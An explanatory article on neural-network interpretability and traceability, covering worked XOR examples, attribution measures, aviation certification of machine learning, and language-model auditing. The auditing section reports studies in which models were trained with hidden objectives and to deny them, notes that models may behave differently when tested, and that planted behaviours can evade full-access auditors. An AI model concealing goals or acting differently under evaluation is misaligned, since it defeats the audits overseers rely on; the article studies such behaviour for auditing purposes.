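# Tracing a neural network's decisions to its parameters, and what modularity and smaller size do for auditing

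## Parameters, activations and how a network produces an output

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. Its input is a list of numbers that represents an image, a sentence or a set of sensor readings. The network multiplies and adds these numbers in a long series of steps to produce another list of numbers, which a person or a program interprets as a label, a next word or a steering command. An automatic procedure called training sets the parameters' values from examples. After training, the input and the parameters together determine the output.

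Anyone who has a network's parameters can print them all and repeat every step of the arithmetic. But people who have to audit a network, or prove that it is safe in a car or a clinic, can seldom say what a given parameter does or which parameters account for a given output. Engineering standards for safety-critical software expect a documented reason for each part of a system, and parameters come without one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for answers in the network's parameters and intermediate results, whereas ordinary testing covers only inputs and outputs. Other researchers try to build networks that need less explaining because they are smaller, have few connections or divide into modules. The evidence on whether any of this helps an auditor comes from networks ranging from about ten parameters to language models with billions.

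### Units, weights and layers

A network consists of units. Each unit takes several numbers x1, x2, …, xn, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds one further constant, the bias:

z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b

The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function to z, and the result is the unit's activation. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Weights and biases are both parameters, but nearly all parameters are weights, so people often use "weights" and "parameters" interchangeably.

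A layer is a set of units that process the same inputs in parallel. In a feedforward network, the simplest kind, the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the forward pass computes all the layers in order, from input to output. The number of parameters grows quickly with layer size. A layer of 1,000 units that takes 1,000 inputs has a million weights and a thousand biases.

A network's parameters stay the same from one input to the next, but it computes new activations for each input. Much of the difficulty in tracing an output arises because the same weight multiplies a different activation each time.

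### A network small enough to work by hand

The function "exclusive or" (XOR) takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit with a yes-or-no output cannot compute it. Such a unit divides the plane of inputs with a straight line and outputs 1 only on one side, but no straight line separates (1,0) and (0,1) from (0,0) and (1,1).

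Two layers are enough. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a solution that they take from an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. Two hidden units, so named because they sit between input and output, feed one output unit:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The network has nine parameters. Four weights, all equal to 1, connect the inputs to the two hidden units, whose biases are 0 and −1. The output unit has weights 1 and −2 and a bias of 0. (Jurafsky and Martin also apply a ReLU to the output, which makes no difference on the four possible inputs of zeros and ones.) A table can list everything the network computes on these inputs.

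| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The rows for (1,0) and (0,1) have identical hidden activations, so nothing computed from them can depend on which input was on. This causes no error, because XOR is 1 in both cases.

The ReLU changes the output for only one input, (0,0). Without it, the output would be (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 + x2 − 1), which simplifies to 2 − (x1 + x2) and gives 2, 1, 1, 0. The first value, for (0,0), should be 0. More generally, a stack of layers with no nonlinear function between them is equivalent to a single layer. The nonlinearity lets a deeper network compute functions that a single linear layer cannot. It also makes the effect of one parameter depend on the values of the others, because a weight that feeds a unit whose sum stays below zero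 has no effect on the output.

### Training

Jurafsky and Martin chose the nine numbers above, but in a real network, training sets the parameters. It starts from small random values and uses a loss function, a formula that scores how far the network's output is from the correct one. For each parameter, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates the slope of the loss, or how much the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats over many examples.

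Suppose the last weight in the XOR network is −1.9 instead of −2. The output for the input (1,1) is then 2 − 1.9 = 0.1, but it should be 0. If the loss is the squared error, its slope with respect to this weight is 2 × 0.1 × h2 = 0.2. A step of one tenth of the slope moves the weight to −1.92 and the output to 0.08. The other three inputs don't change the weight, because h2 is zero for all of them, which makes the slope zero.

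So training moves the weight close to −2 because that lowers the loss, and no one records what the weight is for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

### From activations to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the text so far, the model looks up a list of numbers in a table of parameters. Most current language models are transformers, in which this list is the starting value of a running total called the residual stream. Each layer adds to the residual stream through two blocks. The attention block carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The MLP block is a small feedforward network of the kind described above, which the model applies at each position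 separately. Apart from some rescaling, the residual stream at any depth is therefore the initial list plus everything the blocks have added up to that point.

"Attention weights" are activations, although "weights" usually means parameters. They set how much one position draws on another, and the model computes them afresh for each text. The matrices in the attention block that produce them are parameters.

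After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by another table of parameters, the unembedding matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the scores 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become probabilities of about 0.055, 0.090, 0.007, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01. The software around the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The pick usually involves a random draw, so two runs on the same prompt can produce different text from identical probabilities. Replaying a conversation exactly therefore requires a record of the draws.

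### Measuring what a change does

In ablation, researchers remove part of a network and check whether the output changes to find out whether that part matters. In the XOR network, setting h2 to zero leaves y = h1, and the outputs become 0, 1, 1, 2. Only the output for (1,1) changes, from 0 to 2, which suggests that h2 handles that case.

Instead of setting an activation to zero, many experiments replace it with a reference value such as its average. The average of h2 over the four inputs is 0.25, and holding h2 at that value gives outputs of −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. All four are now wrong, though none by as much as the error from setting h2 to zero. An ablation result therefore means little unless the experimenters state what replaced the missing part. Barez and colleagues also recommend ablating random parts of the same size for comparison, since removing any part may make a network worse.

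A language model outputs a set of probabilities for the next token, and changes in that output can be measured with cross-entropy, which compares the probabilities with the correct answer. For one prediction, cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was 0.74, the cross-entropy is 0.30, and if it was 0.10, the cross-entropy is 2.30. Language models are trained to minimize the average cross-entropy over a large body of text.

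The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, without needing a correct answer. For instance, P and Q can be a network's probabilities before and after an ablation. The divergence is the sum of P·log(P/Q) over all the tokens. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the intact network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the ablated one gives them 0.5 and 0.5. The KL divergence is then 0.37. It would be zero if the two sets were identical. It is not symmetrical, so swapping P and Q changes it to 0.51.

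A cut-down network can match the original's loss and still make different predictions. For example, if the first of three tokens is correct, the original might give the tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the cut-down network gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Both networks have a cross-entropy of 0.51, but the KL divergence between their predictions is 0.22.

### Replaying a computation and explaining it

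One way to explain why the XOR network outputs 0 on (1,1) is to replay the computation in the last row of the table. The sum is 2, h1 is 2, h2 is 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. This replay is complete and exact. A replay of a language model's computation would be too, but it would run to billions of lines.

Another answer is that h1 counts how many inputs are on, h2 comes on only when both are, and the output subtracts twice h2 to cancel the count in that case. This is an explanation because it gives the purpose of each part. It also applies to inputs that nobody has run, so it can be wrong. On the input (2,0), only one input is on, so h1 should be 1, h2 should be 0 and the output should be 1. The arithmetic instead gives h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and an output of 0. The first unit actually adds up the inputs, and the second is the amount by which their sum exceeds 1. The descriptions "how many are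 on" and "both are on" happened to fit the four earlier cases.

The best way to learn what the network does on a single input, such as (2,0), is to run it on that input. But an auditor usually wants to know about a whole class of inputs, such as whether a model ever gives a certain kind of answer, and there are far too many to run. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10^47 different ten-token prompts. Barez and colleagues also argue that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal.

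Every parameter is visible and the arithmetic is exact, so why is it hard to say what a parameter is for? In the XOR network the explanation came easily because there were two hidden units and each had one job. The usual route to an explanation, as Sharkey and colleagues describe it, is to break the network into parts, propose a role for each part and test the proposal, and large networks resist the very first step. They do not come apart naturally into units, attention blocks or layers with one role each. (How to credit a single weight with a share of an output is a further problem.)

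One suspected cause is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French" or "the text mentions a dog". In superposition, the network stores more features than it has dimensions, or separate numbers, to hold them. The features then overlap, so reading one picks up some interference from the others.

In the smallest case, two features share one activation. Suppose French text adds 1 to the activation and a mention of a dog subtracts 1. A ReLU applied to the activation recovers French, and a ReLU applied to its negative recovers the dog. This fails only when both features are present and cancel out. If each appears independently in one text out of ten, that happens in one text out of a hundred. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and find that the recovery approaches perfection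 as the features become rarer, whereas a purely linear reading always loses at least half the variance of each. This sharing makes it hard to tell what a parameter does, because a weight that multiplies this activation carries information about French on one input and about a dog on another.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. Their small network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were common, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent nine times out of ten, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. They thought it very unclear how far this applies to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Units that respond to several unrelated things are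 common in these models, but they can also arise without superposition.

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers believe carries out one behaviour. Its parts may be single units, whole attention blocks or features. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating it and, separately, ablating everything outside it. In a small two-layer transformer, for example, researchers found a circuit that continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, one attention component marks each token with the token before it, and a second uses the marks to find what followed the earlier B, which is C. Most circuits are less clear-cut. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and it typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

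## What traceability means, and what audits do without it

An explanation that covers 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour leaves much unexplained for someone deciding whether a network may be used in an aircraft. That person will probably ask whether the network is traceable. Engineers, lawyers and researchers between them use "traceable" to mean at least four different things.

### Four senses of one word

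Imagine a camera system that reads the signs beside a runway while an aircraft taxis. On a foggy morning it labels a red "do not enter" sign as a yellow information sign, and an investigator has to find out why.

Requirements traceability is a documented link from each part of a system to the requirement that justifies it, and back. An investigator can test for it by picking a part and asking which requirement it serves, then picking a requirement, such as "the system shall detect red signs in fog", and asking which parts implement it. The link can be as simple as a comment above a function with the requirement's number in it, an example from *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018). Whoever wrote the comment had to think about why the function was there, though the comment doesn't prove that the function works.

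Causal traceability means being able to say which parameters produced a given output, and how. An investigator who thinks a certain group of weights turned red into yellow can test this by changing those weights, which should correct this label without changing the labels of other signs. The XOR network passes this kind of test easily, because changing its last weight affects only the output for (1,1).

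Traceability to training data in the weak sense means knowing which version of which dataset produced the weights. In the strong sense, it means knowing which examples made the weights what they are, so that removing those examples and training again would change the output. In the XOR training step, only the example (1,1) changed the last weight, but in a large network a huge number of examples each change a given weight slightly.

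The weak form is still useful. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) lists five things that together determine an image network's output: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the finished network and the input image. If every step is deterministic, an investigator who has all five can retrain the network and reproduce its misreading of the sign exactly, but still won't know which training images caused the error.

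Finally, record-keeping means storing what a system did, when, on what input and in which version. For an investigator, the log is good enough if it can be used to reconstruct what happened that foggy morning.

The European Union's AI Act uses "traceability" in the record-keeping sense. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so as to give "a level of traceability" that suits the system's purpose. The logs should help people notice risky situations and monitor the system in use. Companies that supply or use such systems must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result, none of which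 concerns parameters.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws (The National Law Review, July 2026).

A system can have one kind of traceability and lack another. A chat service that stores every prompt, model version and random draw can replay a conversation exactly, though nobody can say why the model wrote what it did. A conventional program may have every function labeled with the number of the requirement it implements, but keep no record of what it did while running. Researchers might one day find the weights that make a network confuse red with yellow, but be unable to trace those weights to any requirement.

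### From a requirement to a line of code

Aviation has the most developed practice of requirements traceability. American and European authorities accept the DO-178C standard as the way to show that airborne software is fit for use. It sorts software into five levels by how bad a failure could be, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety), and software at higher levels must meet more objectives.

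Engineers start with high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do. They refine these into low-level requirements, which are concrete enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Each piece of code links to a low-level requirement, and each low-level requirement links to a high-level one unless it follows from a design decision. The links run in both directions. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that engineers can produce all this in any order, so long as the final documents and code are consistent.

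Suppose a high-level requirement is that the crew must hear a warning when the aircraft is too low. A low-level requirement is to compare the measured height with 500 feet, and one line of code does this. A reviewer then finds a neighbouring line that silences the warning when the flaps are down, but no requirement mentions flaps. That line is either unnecessary or does something nobody asked for. If a requirement has no code behind it, somebody probably forgot to implement it.

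Testing provides another check. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them and look for code that never ran. They would find the line about flaps this way too, because no test would have set the flaps.

### Why the links break at the weights

Most of a neural network's code is a short loop that multiplies and adds. This code would look much the same in a network that reads signs and in one that estimates fuel use, because the two networks differ in their weights. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) describe the resulting "traceability issue" in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. A learning algorithm sets the weights and people cannot read them, so it is practically impossible to map their values to the functions that the network performs.

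The testing check also stops working, because it becomes too easy to pass. Every input runs the entire loop. Dmitriev and his co-authors cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen test input achieved 100 per cent code coverage. Because all the code runs, testers can't find an unwanted behaviour hidden in the weights by looking for lines that were never executed.

Aravantinos and Diehl place the break in traceability a step earlier, at the low-level requirements. Engineers turn to neural networks when they can't split a task such as "recognise a pedestrian" into sub-problems concrete enough to program. In computer vision, trained networks outperformed decades of hand-made decompositions. The difficulty therefore comes from the task, and readable weights would not remove it, because there would still be no low-level requirements to trace them to.

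Darren Cofer, an engineer at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, goes further. The slides for his 2023 talk, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe the traceability objectives as irrelevant to machine learning. A model's layers, units, weights and individual lines of code don't represent design choices that trace back to specific requirements, since no engineer chose the value of any particular weight.

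The value of better interpretability depends on which of these arguments is right. If the only problem is that people cannot read weights, a good explanation of the weights would solve it. Such an explanation would also partly answer Aravantinos and Diehl's argument. An engineer who found a part of the network that detects red borders could then write the missing low-level requirement, since Aravantinos and Diehl allow documents to appear in any order. Cofer's argument is harder to answer for a single weight, but it seems weaker for a larger part that engineers have identified, tested and decided to keep, because keeping it is a kind of design choice.

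### Tracing the data and the engineers instead

Aravantinos and Diehl looked for substitutes that engineers could use immediately. In ordinary software, the low-level requirements and the architecture contain everything a programmer needs to write the code. The equivalent for a network is everything required to produce the weights through training: the training dataset, the network's architecture and what they call the learning configuration, which includes the loss function, the settings of the training algorithm, the random seeds and the software and hardware versions.

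The dataset then needs links to the requirements. For a requirement such as "the function shall recognize obstacles in urban context", a single link from the whole dataset would be useless, because it would justify every urban picture equally. They therefore add a "domain coverage model", which splits the urban setting into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each picture links to one part, and each part links to the requirement. A part is too broad to justify its pictures if it has too many of them, and too narrow if there are too few to fill it. They don't specify how many pictures are too many.

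Even drawing up such a model can expose a misunderstanding. Does a stretch of motorway inside the city limits count as urban?

Aravantinos and Diehl considered having the software list the training examples that most influenced each weight. They rejected the idea because a reviewer who doesn't know what a weight does would learn nothing from its list. They propose tracing the engineers' decisions instead. Engineers arrive at a network by trial and error, so each version should be linked to the one before it, with the scores of both on an agreed metric. The metric might penalize mistaking a pedestrian for a car but not the reverse. Engineers would then justify the final network by showing that each version improved on the last.

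They admit that a developer can cheat by submitting the last version and claiming it was the first attempt. Requiring everyone to start from a catalogue of simple approved networks and add one layer at a time would make this harder. But some designs are no better than simpler ones until they have many layers, so the rule would also block good networks. The scheme also assumes that the dataset never changes.

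The SAFECOMP safety conference rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl printed the anonymous reviews in an appendix. One reviewer, though fairly positive, objected that links between requirements and training data give no confidence that the trained network will fulfil the requirements. This objection is serious because the links justify only what goes into training, while the aircraft runs the weights that training produces.

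### The runway-sign prototype

The misread sign was an invented incident, but a prototype runway-sign reader exists. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built it in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* to see how far a network could get under the existing rules. The basic version only reads signs aloud to the pilot, who can still see them, so it falls under level D, the lowest level at which a failure has any effect on safety.

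The prototype uses YOLOv2, a standard object-detection network, on pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. One requirement is to detect signs 10 to 30 pixels high with an average precision above 95 per cent. The team found no public collection of runway-sign pictures, so it generated 500 with a flight simulator and took about 50 from videos, such as cockpit footage on YouTube. It used just over half of the simulated pictures for training. The average precision was above 99 per cent on a test set of simulated and real pictures.

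The team concluded that such a network can meet all the level D objectives. This is mostly because the objectives for low-level requirements don't apply at level D, so nobody has to trace the weights to anything. The team counted the training pictures as part of the requirements and had people review them against the written requirements. The test was also small, with only about 50 real images, and the team acknowledges that the numbers in the system requirements are arbitrary.

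Level C applies to a version that can warn the crew or brake the aircraft automatically. It is more demanding and brings back the low-level requirements. For *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues added a second network with a different architecture, Faster R-CNN. A different person built it in a different programming language and trained it on pictures from a different flight simulator.

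A monitor compares the two networks' outputs. Each network gives the type of sign and draws a box around it. The monitor divides the area where the boxes overlap by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. The monitor blocks the output if the score is below 0.32 or the networks disagree about the type of sign. The team chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time. The team reports a mean score of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54, but the second figure must be a mistake because scores between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.47.

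The team checked the design against 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. It met 14 directly and covered 4 more by testing the model instead of the final executable code. For the other 5, it argued that having two networks and a monitor was justification enough. Those 5 include tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones and showing that the tests cover the low-level requirements.

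So the weights are no more traceable at level C than at level D. The second network limits the damage from an error in the first, as long as it doesn't make the same error. Separate datasets and developers should make shared errors less likely, but the team gives no figure for how often both networks are wrong together. Both datasets also had to cover the same three airports, and both came from simulators.

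The study did achieve traceability for the data. A tool called DataTrace tags each picture with the airport, weather, time of day and camera position, and links the tags to written data requirements. The investigator of the foggy-morning incident could use it to look up how many pictures of foggy mornings were in the training data. If there were none, that would be a plausible cause, and the investigator could find it without examining the network's weights.

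### What aviation regulators ask for

Dmitriev and colleagues compared the level C objectives with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2023 guidance for machine learning and found that the guidance has no counterpart to tracing low-level requirements. EASA instead asks for "learning assurance", which is planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle inputs that were not in its training data and withstand small disturbances.

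The process has the shape of a W. Conventional systems engineering uses a V, with requirements going down the left side to the code and tests coming back up the right side. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, describe the version for machine learning:

1. Engineers write the requirements for the machine-learning component, then collect, label and process data to match them.
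2. They choose the metrics, the candidate architectures and the computing environment for training.
3. They train and compare models until they have a best one.
4. They evaluate that model on a separate test set, looking at how well it generalizes and where it fails. This is the middle peak of the W.
5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the machine that trained it.
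6. They check that the converted model is still accurate and that it meets its limits on time and memory.
7. An independent check confirms that the data fit the requirements and that the engineers used them correctly, and conventional tests of the whole system follow.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that EASA wants several kinds of traceability. Developers should document the whole path from raw data to deployed model, so that an auditor can find the root cause of an anomaly. The system should also record data in operation for accident investigators. EASA asks for causal traceability only in a weaker form. It expects developers to be able to explain a model's behaviour "to an appropriate extent", for instance with heat maps for vision systems, and to add other safety measures where full insight is not possible.

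At first, EASA will accept no machine-learning components at levels A or B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it also will not lower a component's level merely because the component is part of a larger system. This is hard to reconcile with the runway-sign design, in which each network is built to level D inside a level C system. An applicant would have to persuade EASA that redundancy justifies the lower level.

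The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) evaluates neural networks case by case. Collins Aerospace brought it a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot, a level D function, and the two agreed in an official "issue paper" on what evidence would be enough. In its roadmap, the FAA says that applicants will have to show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements and that humans can understand or oversee them. But in meetings with industry, the agency has asked for measurable properties of the finished model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. It worries that the planned joint standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the product. The worry is reasonable, because a team can follow all seven steps of the W and still produce a bad network.

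That joint standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, would do for machine learning what DO-178C did for ordinary software. The standards bodies SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe set up a committee for it in 2019. The standard's first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards, and only up to level C. The committee's slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a publication target of June 2026.

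The committee missed that target. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December and a meeting on 7 December. A companion document of use cases is due in mid-2027.

EASA's own rules are also unfinished. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. The agency's latest guidance, which it put out for comment in June, also covers reinforcement learning and systems that may run with no human present.

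### Auditing a language model

Language models have nothing like DO-178C. An auditor typically gets a finished model with no low-level requirements to check it against, and wants to know whether it will do something harmful or is hiding something. The auditor's methods depend on the kind of access they have to the model.

With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts and read the answers. Like any behavioural test, this can catch misbehaviour but not rule it out, and a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Some auditors have grey-box access, which gives them a little more information, such as token probabilities.

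White-box access gives the auditor the model's weights and all its activations. The auditor can then calculate which changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely, instead of guessing. The auditor can also ablate parts of the model, alter activations while it runs, or train it a little further to see whether a hidden ability appears. Most of these methods work without anyone knowing what a particular weight does.

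In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that serious audits need white-box access. They also want auditors to see the training data, code and documentation, which they call outside-the-box access.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a controlled test of auditing. They gave a language model the secret aim of pleasing reward models, the automatic graders that score answers during training, even where the graders are wrong. They did this by training it on texts describing 52 supposed flaws in the graders, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained the model not to admit to the aim. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with it.

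Three of the four teams had both the weights and the training data, and all three found the secret aim. The fourth could only send prompts, and it failed. This doesn't show that having the weights was why the three succeeded, because no team had the weights without the data. The training data included texts that described the flaws in plain English, so a team could make much progress by searching them.

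Access to the weights helped less in a larger experiment. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation, across 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools, some of which only sent prompts while others read the models' internals. The agent did best with the prompt-only tools, especially those in which another model wrote a wide variety of prompts. Tools that read the internals helped in some cases. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tried them alone but did not make the agent more successful, perhaps because it could not use the evidence well.

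So access to the weights did not determine whether an audit succeeded in that experiment. Better tools could change this, but they may not be enough against a determined developer, because cryptographic work shows that a planted behaviour can stay hidden even from an auditor with full access to a network's weights.

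## Whether a single weight has a contribution of its own

The most literal form of causal traceability would be a list that gives every weight its share of one output. An auditor with full access to a network can compute such a list in several ways, but different methods can give different results, and they do even for the nine-parameter XOR network.

### Three measures of a contribution

Ablation gives the simplest measure. If y is the network's output on one input, then

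contribution of w = y − (y with w set to zero)

Measuring a weight's contribution by setting it to zero assumes that zero is a fair substitute for the missing weight, and that it makes sense to remove one weight while leaving all the others unchanged.

Gradient times weight avoids removing anything:

contribution of w = (slope of y with respect to w) × w

Backpropagation computes the slopes for all weights at once, so this measure takes little computation. It estimates the effect of ablating w by assuming that the output would keep changing at its present rate as w shrank to zero. Pruning shrinks a network by removing the weights that matter least. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* that one of the first pruning algorithms used the same score, with the loss in place of the output.

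The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Set all n weights to zero and restore them one at a time in a random order. A weight's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment of its return, over all possible orders:

contribution of w = sum over S of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S and w) − V(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of the other weights, |S| is the number of weights in the set, and V is the output when only the listed weights are present. The values add up to the difference between the full network's output and the output with all the weights removed. A weight that never changes the output gets zero, two interchangeable weights get equal values, and a weight's value for the sum of two outputs is the sum of its values for each. According to *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), no other way of assigning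 values meets all four conditions.

The formula counts every order of restoring the weights equally, even though most of the partly restored networks work too badly for anyone to use. The number of possible sets of weights also doubles with each extra weight. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applies the formula to whole units, which are far fewer than weights.

### The measures on the XOR network

On the input (1,1), the XOR network has h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and an output of 0.

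| Parameter | Value | Output without it | Contribution by ablation | Gradient times weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 to h1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 to h1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 to h2 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| x2 to h2 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| bias of h2 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| h1 to output | 1 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| h2 to output | −2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

(The other two biases are zero and contribute nothing.)

Removing the output weight 1 changes the output from 0 to −2, removing the output weight −2 changes it from 0 to 2, and removing both leaves it at 0. These two contributions add up correctly because the output is a sum of one term for each weight, and here the two large terms cancel.

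One layer earlier, the effects of removing single weights don't add up to the effect of removing them together. Removing either of the weights into h2 turns that unit off and raises the output by 2. Removing both raises the output by 2 rather than 4, the sum of the single effects, because removing one weight already turns the unit off.

Shapley values make the contributions add up to the total by giving each of these weights −1, but only if they are the only two parameters included. If the bias of h2 is also included, each weight gets −5/3 and the bias gets 4/3. The total is still −2. A weight's share therefore depends on which other parameters the analyst includes, and nothing in the network determines that choice.

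All these numbers are for one input. On (1,0), h2 is zero, so the output weight −2 contributes nothing by ablation or by gradient. The two measures can also give different results. On (0.5,0), the sum in h2 is −0.5 and the unit is off, so the gradient for its bias is zero, and so is gradient times weight. But the bias keeps the unit off. Without it, h2 would be 0.5 and the output would fall from 0.5 to −0.5, so the bias contributes 1 by ablation.

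With gradient times weight, the scores of a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias add up to the total score of its outgoing weights. For h2 on (1,1), the incoming scores are −2, −2 and 2, which add up to the −2 of the outgoing weight. Tanaka and colleagues proved that this holds at every hidden unit in a feedforward ReLU network. Biases aside, every layer therefore has the same total score, so a weight in a large layer scores less on average than a weight in a small one, and a low score may reflect only the size of the weight's layer. Pruning programs that rely on such scores can delete the largest layer entirely while removable weights remain elsewhere.

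### Different weights, same function

Swapping the two hidden units of the XOR network, along with all their weights, does not change the function the network computes, a property called permutation symmetry. A layer of 1,000 units has more than 10^2,567 possible orders, and all of them produce the same behaviour.

Rescaling also leaves the network's output unchanged, though this is less obvious. If we multiply the weights into h2 and its bias by 10, they become 10, 10 and −10, and if we divide its outgoing weight by 10, it becomes −0.2. On (1,1) the unit's activation is now 10, and its contribution to the output is still −0.2 × 10 = −2. The same holds for every input and any positive factor, because multiplying a number by a positive factor before a ReLU has the same effect as multiplying it afterwards.

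"This weight is large" therefore means little in a ReLU network, since anyone can make the weight small and compensate elsewhere. The slope on its own fails too, because it shrinks as the weight grows. Several other statements survive rescaling:

- the weight's sign, and whether it is zero
- its ratio to another weight into the same unit, if both weights come directly from the network's inputs
- its contribution by ablation, by gradient times weight or by Shapley value
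- the product of the weights along a path from an input to the output, as *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) proves

Such statements also remain true when the units are reordered, provided they identify the unit by what it does or by its connections. The phrase "the weight from x1 to the second unit" refers to a different weight if the reordering puts another unit second.

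*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a region of parameter settings where the function determines the parameters up to these two symmetries. The number of independent ways to vary the function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, or 9 − 2 = 7 for the XOR architecture. But the paper also constructs regions with further redundancy, even though no unit there is superfluous.

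Their result assumes that one knows the function on every input. A truth table is much weaker evidence because it covers only four. The network y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) also computes XOR correctly on those four inputs, but it subtracts the inputs from each other instead of adding them. On (1,1), both of its hidden units output 0. The two networks disagree on (2,0), where this one outputs 2 and the original outputs 0.

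In language models, even more changes to the weights leave the output the same. The two matrices in an attention block that determine which tokens it attends to matter only through their product. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that one can multiply one of them by any invertible matrix and undo this in the other. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar change to the whole residual stream. It rotates everything that the blocks write to the stream and builds the reverse rotation into the matrices that read from it. Nearly every weight changes, but the output stays the same up to rounding. The aim was to make models easier to compress by removing unusually large activations. A single weight in one of these matrices therefore depends on a choice of axes that the model's behaviour does not fix.

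### Weights and parts that cover for one another

Ablation contributions stay the same under permutation and rescaling, but not under a change of axes. They can also miss a part that has a backup. If either of two parts can do a job alone, removing only one changes nothing, so both appear useless until someone removes them together.

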